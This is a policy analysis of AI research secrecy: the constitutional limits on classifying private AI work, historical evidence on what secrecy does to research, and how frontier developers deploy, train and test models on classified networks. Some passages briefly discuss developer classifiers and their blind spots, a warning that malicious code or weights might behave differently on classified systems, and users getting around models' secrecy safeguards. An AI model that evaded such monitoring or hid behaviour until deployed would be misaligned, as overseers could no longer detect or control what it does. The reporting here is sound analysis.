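The question returned to court in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the government said he needed an export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. It then withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing, so other courts may find the rulings in Bernstein's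 favour persuasive but do not have to follow them.

### Could Congress make private AI research secret?

Some people want a law for AI modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher examine a version in which Congress would let agencies classify AI research, even if a company or university paid for it. Anyone who published it without permission would face penalties similar to those for leaking other secrets. Supporters hope this would keep dangerous methods from criminals and terrorists and slow down rival states. Mark works for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which trains people to work on AI safety, and Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI. Both support restricting dangerous AI, so the legal obstacles they concede deserve particular attention.

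The President could not create a system for classifying private AI research without Congress. The executive order on classification does not normally cover privately funded research. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to obtain supplies for national defence, lets officials put government orders first, prevent hoarding and collect information from companies. It gives them no clear power to stop a scientist from publishing. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying private AI research would need a new statute that gave an agency explicit authority.

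**What would the statute cover?** Restricted Data is a broad category, but all of it concerns nuclear weapons and materials. AI has no equally clear boundary. Congress could define which AI research is secret in several ways, but each has a weakness.

- It could cover research on how to train models that use more than a set amount of computing power. A technique that a student tests on a small model may also work on a very large one, however, so the law could reach much of ordinary computer science.
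- It could cover results that would give a model a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is narrower and easier to justify. But researchers often cannot tell what a method will make possible until they have tried it, and under a "born secret" rule they could be holding a secret without knowing it.
- It could cover model weights above a certain level of capability. Weights are easy to identify, but the law would leave the knowledge of how to make them free.
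- It could let an agency keep a list of secret topics and update it as the field changed. Ordinary rule-making is slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public then has between 30 and 180 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Those stages alone could last from seven months to a year, and a list of AI techniques might be out of date before it took effect.

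Congress could shorten the last process. Agencies can already skip public comment for rules on military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and a court accepted this for a 2003 rule that let aviation officials revoke pilots' licences on security grounds. But a fast, secret process would give researchers less chance to challenge a bad definition before it applied to them.

The free-speech objection is harder to fix by drafting. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, so the government would probably have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government could cite Hiroshima when it defended nuclear secrecy, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction. They saw no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even human extinction. A court would probably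 protect university research most strongly and might protect a company's research less, though Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover both.

They think the government could more easily restrict the models themselves. Training algorithms are likely to count as speech, because engineers write them in languages that other engineers read and discuss them in papers and courses. Nobody uses a model's weights to explain an idea to another person. In that respect, weights resemble the object code that the appeals court left unprotected in Bernstein's case.

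If the government required a licence to release a model, it might avoid the strictest First Amendment test. Even if a court treated the model as speech, it could uphold a licensing system that had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and that required the government to justify each refusal. The government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. This reading of the cases is plausible, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or model weights are speech.

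Enforcement would also be difficult. A secret marking would not stop a journal or newspaper from publishing a classified AI paper it had obtained, so the government would have to go to court. It could prosecute the person who leaked the paper, but a trial might reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks inside their agencies. People who leak Restricted Data usually face charges under the Espionage Act instead of the Atomic Energy Act, so the courts have had few chances to test the nuclear law that an AI statute would copy.

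**Much of the knowledge is already public.** Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model. A new American law could not make either secret again, and it would not bind scientists in other countries. AI companies already keep many of their newest methods secret for commercial reasons. For those methods, the law would mainly give the state, rather than the company, the decision to publish and add criminal penalties for leaks.

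Supporters can reply that a single unpublished result may still matter in a field whose foundations are public. Nuclear fission was public knowledge by 1939, but in 1940 American scientists withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite an official history of classification that suggests the German project might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American paper. Some historians are less sure, because other German researchers suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army still considered pure graphite too expensive.

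The example supports keeping a specific finding secret before anyone publishes it, a much narrower step than classifying a whole field. It also needed no law, because the scientists kept quiet voluntarily. Scarce materials were a further barrier to nuclear weapons, since a state that knew how to build a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which other governments try to control. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, but once a company has trained a model, anyone who copies its weights can run it on far less hardware than training it required.

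The case for a broad "born secret" law for AI is weak on present evidence. Its definition would be unclear, the courts might reject it, and it would not cover the most widely useful knowledge. A narrower law covering weights, or unpublished instructions for causing a specific and serious harm, would have a better chance.

### AI Forge and open research for defence

The government's newest AI research programme for universities relies on open work. In June 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, and NSF announced AI Forge. A federal AI standards centre is working with them. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme will bring together universities, frontier AI developers, and defence and intelligence agencies to work on problems that matter for national security but offer companies little immediate profit. Its first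 subjects were understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping models under human control, and making them resistant to attack.

DARPA's *AI Forge* is a public list of research challenges that came out of a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI developers helped choose the problems, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. One challenge is to build secure enclosures for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), so that an agent working with material at several classification levels cannot leak secrets from one level to another. University teams can study this without seeing any secrets, and the programme will give them access to advanced models and computing power.

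DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes the work as fundamental research. Projects last up to a year and were expected to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. DARPA wants participants to share the intellectual property they produce, preferably under open-source licences, which let others use and change it freely. It told universities that could not accept a shared arrangement not to respond. GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's website, gives the rules for applicants in *About AI Forge*. The rules require every project to qualify as fundamental research, encourage the Apache 2.0 licence, and limit first-round projects to $1.5 million each.

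The published terms contain no explicit rule on academic papers. Under NSDD-189, unclassified fundamental research should be free to publish unless a statute restricts it, so researchers have good reason to expect that they can publish. But an open-source licence for a project's software does not guarantee that they may publish everything they learn. That will depend on the final contracts, and perhaps on any conditions that AI companies attach to the use of their models. DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified research, and whether terms such as publication restrictions would delay their signing a contract. The answers would help DARPA find universities for classified work later, but the questions do not mean that it plans to make AI Forge secret.

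AI Forge restricts who can take part more than it restricts results. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Any participant who is not a citizen, including a permanent resident, needs a written justification and government approval before the team presents its proposal. Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs) and University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs), which do much of the government's secret research, may not take part.

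Riverside Research, a non-profit, manages the competition and negotiates the contracts. It was Columbia University's military electronics laboratory until the university separated it in 1967. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including MIT and Harvard, but no active projects or published results. The first round of applications has closed, and the next schedule is due on 23 October 2026, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

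## What does secrecy do to research?

Governments keep research secret mainly to delay rivals. The same rules can slow the spread of knowledge at home, let errors go unnoticed and hide misconduct. Of these four effects, researchers have measured only the slower spread of knowledge at home. The evidence on the others comes from expert judgement and individual cases, which can show that an effect is real but not how common it is.

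### Wartime patents and later invention

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), by one of the two economists who studied OSRD's contracts, examines the secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued during the Second World War and what happened to the secret inventions and the firms that owned them. Congress revived the power to issue these orders on 1 July 1940, and by the end of the war officials had used it more than 11,000 times, on roughly one application in 25. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could have an order imposed, but all four had to agree to lift it, and the inventor had no right of appeal.

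Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, about three-quarters of the total. The Patent Office had granted 6,353 of them by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war. He measured later invention by counting citations, which are a patent's references to earlier related inventions. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent.

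A simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead, because officials picked out the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore used the way the programme ended. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than one filed in 1945. An order added more than two years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940 or 1941, but made no clear difference to one filed in 1945. His comparison amounts to this:

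cost of longer secrecy = (citation gap for patents filed in 1945) − (citation gap for patents filed in 1940)

Each gap is the chance that later patents cite a secret patent, minus the chance that they cite an open patent from the same technical class and filing year. If longer secrecy does no harm, the two gaps should be about equal.

The harm from secrecy appeared only when Gross separated OSRD's contractors from other patent owners. Among owners without an OSRD contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. He found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. He also found none among OSRD's contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms.

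Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and the difference later faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so his data omit the earliest follow-ups. He got similar results by tracing new technical words through patent titles, which avoids that problem.

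Some owners also stopped patenting in fields where they had received orders. Gross looked at owners that had patented in a field before the war and then received at least one order there. By his estimate, an owner whose wartime applications in the field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with almost none secret. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was largest for owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents, and again he found no significant effect on OSRD's contractors. Some of these owners may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

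The study's evidence on commercial use comes from only one company, DuPont. The study searched five of the company's catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945. About one in ten of the terms from non-secret patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

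Secrecy may have done little harm to the country as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before the war and continued to grow after it, though Gross had no clean comparison to settle the question. His clearest finding is that small firms without a government research contract lost a good deal, while firms with one lost little that he could detect.

### How long do technical secrets last?

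Gross also checked whether the orders kept the inventions out of public view, by following 1,143 word stems that first appeared in wartime patent titles. Stems from secret patents suddenly became more common in other patents and in books in 1945, when the orders ended, and not before. The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions out of the open literature. This does not show that they delayed foreign governments, which could have used spies or made the same discoveries themselves.

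In the best-known estimate of that delay, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1970) concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and might become known in as little as one. The physicist Frederick Seitz led its nine members, who included Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb. They recommended leaving research and early development open and protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, which are harder for a rival to work out independently. They thought the government could cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent.

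The task force presented its claim as a guess ("one may guess") and gave no data on how many secrets there were or how long each had lasted. Its members had long experience of secret work, but they were more likely to hear about secrets that had leaked than about those that had held. They said, for example, that Britain and China had developed hydrogen bombs without much delay. But China first tested one in 1967, fifteen years after the United States, and also had to build the industry to make it, so the example is weak evidence either way. The graphite measurement that American scientists withheld in 1940 is a better example of a secret that may have held back a rival.

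The task force also argued that secrecy slowed American technology. It reported that the country's lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after a similar release in the mid-1950s. These fields might have grown quickly anyway, but the claim fits what Gross later found.

### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

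Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography several years before Diffie and Hellman did. This kind of cryptography removes the need to exchange a secret key first. In January 1970 James Ellis showed that it was possible in principle if the receiver took part in the encryption. He built on an older idea for protecting a communications line, in which the receiver adds noise and then subtracts it. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* explains that the American government had classified that idea.

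Ellis's scheme relied on enormous tables and was impractical. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a workable method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. Cocks's method is essentially the MIT system of 1977, now called RSA.

Malcolm Williamson then described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. It works a little like a box with two padlocks:

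1. The sender turns the message into a number, A, raises it to a secret power *k* and sends the result, Aᵏ.
2. The receiver raises that to another secret power, *l*, and sends back Aᵏˡ.
3. The sender undoes *k* and sends Aˡ.
4. The receiver undoes *l* and reads A.

Both sides divide each result by a large prime number and keep only the remainder. This makes it easy to raise a number to a power but very hard for an eavesdropper to work out which power the sender used. Williamson noted that his method needed three transmissions for each message, while Cocks's needed two, and that it would be secure only as long as nobody found a good way to work out that power.

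| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | Cocks, 1973 | MIT researchers, 1977 | 4 years |
| A method close to Diffie and Hellman's | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that GCHQ began to publish its papers only in December 1997, and Diffie accepted that the agency had made the discovery independently. The gaps of two to six years are close to the task force's guess, and there was no known leak.

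Secrecy kept other governments from learning the method from GCHQ's papers for a few years. That could have been valuable to an agency that also breaks foreign codes, but there is little public evidence that Britain used its lead. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ was reluctant to adopt the method because it was unsure that it was foolproof. Outside mathematicians could have helped to test it. GCHQ also kept quiet to hide how closely it worked with the NSA, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*, which summarises an interview with Cocks and a former GCHQ chief scientist.

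By keeping public-key cryptography secret, Britain gave up the patents and most of the credit, and American researchers founded the field. The secrecy delayed public access to the method by only a few years. After 1977 the mathematics was public, so GCHQ's continued silence could protect only the agency's relationships and working habits.

### Can cleared scientists check one another?

The 1970 task force warned that classification can stifle "critical discussion and review". It also thought that isolation from other scientists was lowering the quality of weapons research and making it harder to recruit the best people. Secrecy may have protected a failing project in the case of the US Navy's A-12 aircraft. In 1912–13, the British navy secretly chose a system for aiming its guns. Some historians blame the secrecy for a poor choice that hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, but others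 dispute that the rejected system was better. No study has compared error rates in secret and open research, so the size of secrecy's effect on errors is unknown.

Defenders of secret research reply that cleared scientists can review one another's work. These scientists have had their own publications, including the *Journal of Defense Research*, which a Defense Science Board task force (1985) examined. Ellis's use of a classified American idea shows that scientists can build on secret work, even from another country. Groups such as JASON also bring academics into secret research for part of the year.

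The strongest support for this reply comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States opened Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and teams from the two laboratories then competed formally to design warheads. Each laboratory had enough experts to find weaknesses in the other's designs and a good reason to look for them. A nuclear test could show whether a design worked. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* describes such a test as in some sense the ultimate "peer review".

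The pairing shows that technical criticism can survive in secret research, but the conditions were unusual. The government paid for two large laboratories with overlapping skills, and explosive nuclear tests gave results that neither could dispute. The United States has not carried out such tests since 1992, so reviewers have had to rely more on calculations, other experiments and old test data. Running two laboratories is also expensive. Mello (2014), of the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, accepts the value of peer review but argues that too much duplication encourages laboratories to look for new missions to justify themselves.

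Both laboratories also worked for the same sponsor, and the University of California ran them for half a century. Rival designers had strong reason to point out a flaw in a warhead, but much less reason to report something that would embarrass the whole programme.

### The human radiation experiments

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate government experiments that had exposed people to radiation. It reported in October 1995. According to a description of the published report on Schweitzer Online (1996), the committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of which used very low doses of radioactive tracers.

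The clearest evidence that secrecy hid misconduct comes from the plutonium injections of the 1940s. Doctors on the Manhattan Project, including researchers at the universities of Chicago and Rochester, injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. A Chicago doctor said in 1974 that patients there had agreed orally, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found no written record of consent that the government could have relied on.

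In December 1946 a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, because it contained nothing the secrecy guide protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission refused. Its declassification officer warned in February 1947 of "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. In April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission wrote to a researcher that documents on human experiments should be secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) printed the letter.

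That same month the Commission set new rules for human experiments. Researchers had to expect that the treatment might help the patient, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and accepted it. In November the Commission added a requirement for written informed consent. It also used these rules to decide which earlier experiments it could declassify, so experiments that had broken the rules stayed secret. The rules circulated very little, even among the Commission's own researchers.

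In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne, the successor to the Chicago laboratory, told the Commission that the laboratory's biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the reports. The Commission refused again. A Rochester official asked for advance warning of any release, partly to protect one of the university's doctors from legal trouble, so the university, like the agency, had a reason to prefer silence. A fuller report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety rules, but the public could not see it until 1971.

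ACHRE also found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research, and that researchers had described some of the experiments in medical journals. Open publication did not stop unethical experiments, so secrecy cannot have been their only cause. But secrecy kept the plutonium patients and their families from learning what had happened, and from suing while the doctors and records were still available. Poor record-keeping made this worse. The committee's investigation of deliberate releases of radiation into the environment raised the known number far above the 13 that GAO had reported in 1993.

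These are individual cases, but they are stronger evidence than most claims that secrecy hides wrongdoing, because the officials stated their motives in the documents. Presidential orders had limited classification to national security since 1951, yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections. ACHRE recommended that the government personally apologise to and compensate people if it had kept information from them to avoid embarrassment or liability, and the secrecy had prevented them from seeking redress.

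## What classified work do frontier AI developers do now?

Private companies built today's frontier AI models with their own money, mainly for commercial customers. The government paid for most of the work on the atomic bomb and owned the results, but an AI developer usually comes to classified work with a finished product of its own. Developers now do four kinds of classified work:

- **Running a finished model on a classified network.** The model answers questions about secret material, but its weights do not change.
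- **Adapting or training a model on classified data.** The data change the weights, so the model itself may become secret.
- **Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.** The model belongs to the company, but the government may keep its test questions and the results secret.
- **Joint research with the nuclear laboratories.** Laboratory scientists use the models in research on weapons, energy and materials, and only some of that research is classified.

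The public record covers running finished models in the most detail and training with secret data in the least. Much of that record comes from company statements, heavily redacted contracts and officials' remarks to reporters.

### The Pentagon's contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each contract allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI was to receive only $2 million immediately, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

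The Intercept sued for AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon and obtained more than 400 pages, which it described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon may give them test data and briefings on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI. In return, they brief officials on future models and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google may also brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings are classified, so the companies' secret work includes giving advice.

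The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. To prevent such conflicts, federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) may not compete for most federal contracts, but the AI developers can both advise the Pentagon on adopting frontier AI and sell it the models.

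In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated new terms with AI companies for using their models on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was already running on some of these networks, but the Pentagon excluded the company after it sought to keep two limits on military use. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists them as OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* also counts seven, but names SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which are Elon Musk's companies.

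By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had switched months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that many of them preferred ChatGPT to Claude, though he was speaking for one side in a lawsuit. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

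The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

The Pentagon runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. These last two are "air-gapped", or isolated from outside networks, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains. An ordinary customer sends questions over the internet to a model on a company's computers. Nobody can do that from an air-gapped network, so the model's weights have to be stored inside it.

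OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out one developer's terms with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Those terms, the contracts and how air-gapped networks operate suggest the following steps.

1. **A host provides the computers.** OpenAI's models may run only in the cloud, which means in data centres and not on equipment such as drones. OpenAI doesn't name the host. Its earlier government product, ChatGPT Gov, can run on Microsoft's cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and both Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements in May.
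2. **Someone brings in the weights.** They can carry a storage device across the air gap or use a guarded transfer point that lets approved files in without letting secrets out. OpenAI's terms do not specify the method or whose staff do it.
3. **Security staff check the files.** Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency (NSA) hacker, has warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently once someone transfers it to a classified one. Weights are harder to check than ordinary software, because nobody can tell everything a model will do by inspecting its numbers.
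4. **Cleared company staff help to run it.** OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances and to involve cleared safety researchers. Its February contract lets the engineers work at military commands, including those in a theatre of operations.
5. **The developer's software screens requests.** OpenAI keeps control of what it calls its "safety stack". This includes classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses.
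6. **Updates come in from outside.** OpenAI may update its classifiers, but its terms do not explain how. A new model or classifier developed outside the network would have to cross the air gap and pass the checks again, so classified users may get it later than the public.

There is no official figure for how long this takes. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before it approved ChatGPT, even for unclassified work, on 31 August 2026. Soldiers and officials use that version on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let users build AI agents or connect a model to their email. The official said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

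### What the developer can see

OpenAI says that its classifiers and control of the deployment will let it verify for itself that the military respects the company's limits. But a request containing secret material is itself secret. An OpenAI employee could read it only with a clearance and a need to know, and could not describe it to colleagues who had neither. The company might therefore have to rely on a few cleared employees, or on summaries that the government allowed to leave the network.

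The contract may deal with this problem, but the government redacted its entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. The absence therefore does not show that those companies have weaker oversight.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may know little about how the military uses its tools in individual operations. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. His answer does not show whether Anthropic lacked the technical means to find out or whether secrecy rules kept the information from him.

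Companies may find the next networks even harder to monitor. In 2026 General Joshua Rudd set up a task force to bring commercial models onto the most highly classified networks of the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare command. He leads both organisations. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing *Politico*, reports that the NSA's AI Security Center will supply most of the expertise and a Cyber Command officer will lead the group. Officials acted because new AI models could find security flaws faster than the best human hackers.

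OpenAI's models are among those the task force wants, but the Pentagon confirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use them under the February agreement. OpenAI would have to sign a new agreement for those agencies to use them.

### Training on classified data

A model can use secret documents without storing them in its weights. For example, its weights stay the same when an analyst gives it fifty Secret reports to summarise. But if engineers train the model on those reports, the weights change, and the model may later repeat parts of the reports to someone else.

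In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to set up secure sites where AI companies could train special versions of their models on classified military data. Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models* summarises the report. Defence officials believed that these models would be better at military vocabulary and intelligence analysis, and that this justified the cost of new security measures.

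The main difficulty is enforcing need to know. An agency can lock up a document, record who reads it and withdraw someone's access, but it cannot easily do the same for one fact stored in a model's billions of weights, and removing the fact after training is extremely difficult. Suppose an agency trains a model on reports from two compartments. It could restrict the model to people approved for both, which might exclude most of the analysts who need it. It could train a separate model for each compartment, but this would cost more and neither model could connect the two sets of reports. Or it could rely on the model to withhold secrets from users not approved to see them, although people often find ways around such safeguards.

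Training a model on Secret data also limits what a company gains from the work. A developer can normally use what it learns from one customer's problems to improve its product for everyone. But weights trained on Secret data would probably have to stay on the government's network, so the government would control the most valuable version of the model, although the company would still own the original. The employees who trained it might also be unable to tell their colleagues what they had learned.

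The report described a plan, so it does not show that any company has begun such training. The published contracts also leave this unclear. All four 2025 contracts include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Later versions add products and services whose descriptions the government has redacted.

Developers can also adapt a model for the military without using any secrets, by changing which requests it refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. The document therefore shows what the Pentagon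 wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training.

### Research with the nuclear laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories hold decades of scientific data that AI developers cannot easily buy, and their supercomputers can produce more by simulating nuclear reactions, ageing materials and the effects of weapons. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the cycle that officials hope for, in which a model suggests an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the results help to train a better model. In 2025 Congress provided $150 million for the Department of Energy's laboratories to build AI models with industry.

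Los Alamos was already running OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. CSIS does not explain how OpenAI delivered the weights. At Sandia, researchers were developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders would order the use of nuclear weapons.

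In December 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked companies and universities how AI could speed up nuclear weapons development and help detect the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. In *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), the agency asked about training, fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular job) and running models in classified settings. It also asked how to connect models to its classified supercomputers, disguise sensitive data, share control of data with partners and estimate the cost. Responses were due on 23 January 2026. The request did not commit NNSA to buying anything, but it shows that the agency was considering training models in secret as well as using finished ones.

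The work would take place at government sites run by contractors, and the AI developer would supply the model and some specialists. A model trained on weapons designs would probably contain Restricted Data, so the developer could not move it to its own facilities, even if it owned the original weights.

The request was part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. It resembles that project more in ambition than in organisation, because it is a large collection of separate projects, many of them on civilian subjects. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects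 including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026), *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. Neither figure separates secret projects from open ones.

AI and computing companies provide much of the support in kind. In October 2026 eleven of them pledged a combined $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Anthropic could therefore contribute to government science while the Pentagon excluded it from military work. Project teams usually keep ownership of their inventions and give the government rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The wartime "long form" patent clause divided the rights similarly.

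Public funding is less certain. More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but by November 2026 Congress had not approved its funding for the new fiscal year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

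These partnerships give spies more targets. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks but do much of their other work on connected systems, and a partner company might be easier to break into. CSIS also warns that if someone tried to steal commercial AI secrets from a laboratory, the government could mistake the attempt for spying on nuclear weapons and respond more severely. This might deter some attackers, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

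### Testing models before release

Some tests of a model's dangerous abilities require secret information. For example, a tester must know the correct instructions for part of a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model has given them. Company staff without security clearances may not be allowed to know those instructions, and publishing the test questions could help someone build the weapon.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can test models in classified settings under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these agreements build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, so that it can measure what a model can do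 as well as what the public version refuses to do.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems, and worked with the government. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, treats this as the background to two presidential documents in June. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified government test of cyber abilities. Three days later, in a memorandum, he told national security agencies to speed up their development and use of AI.

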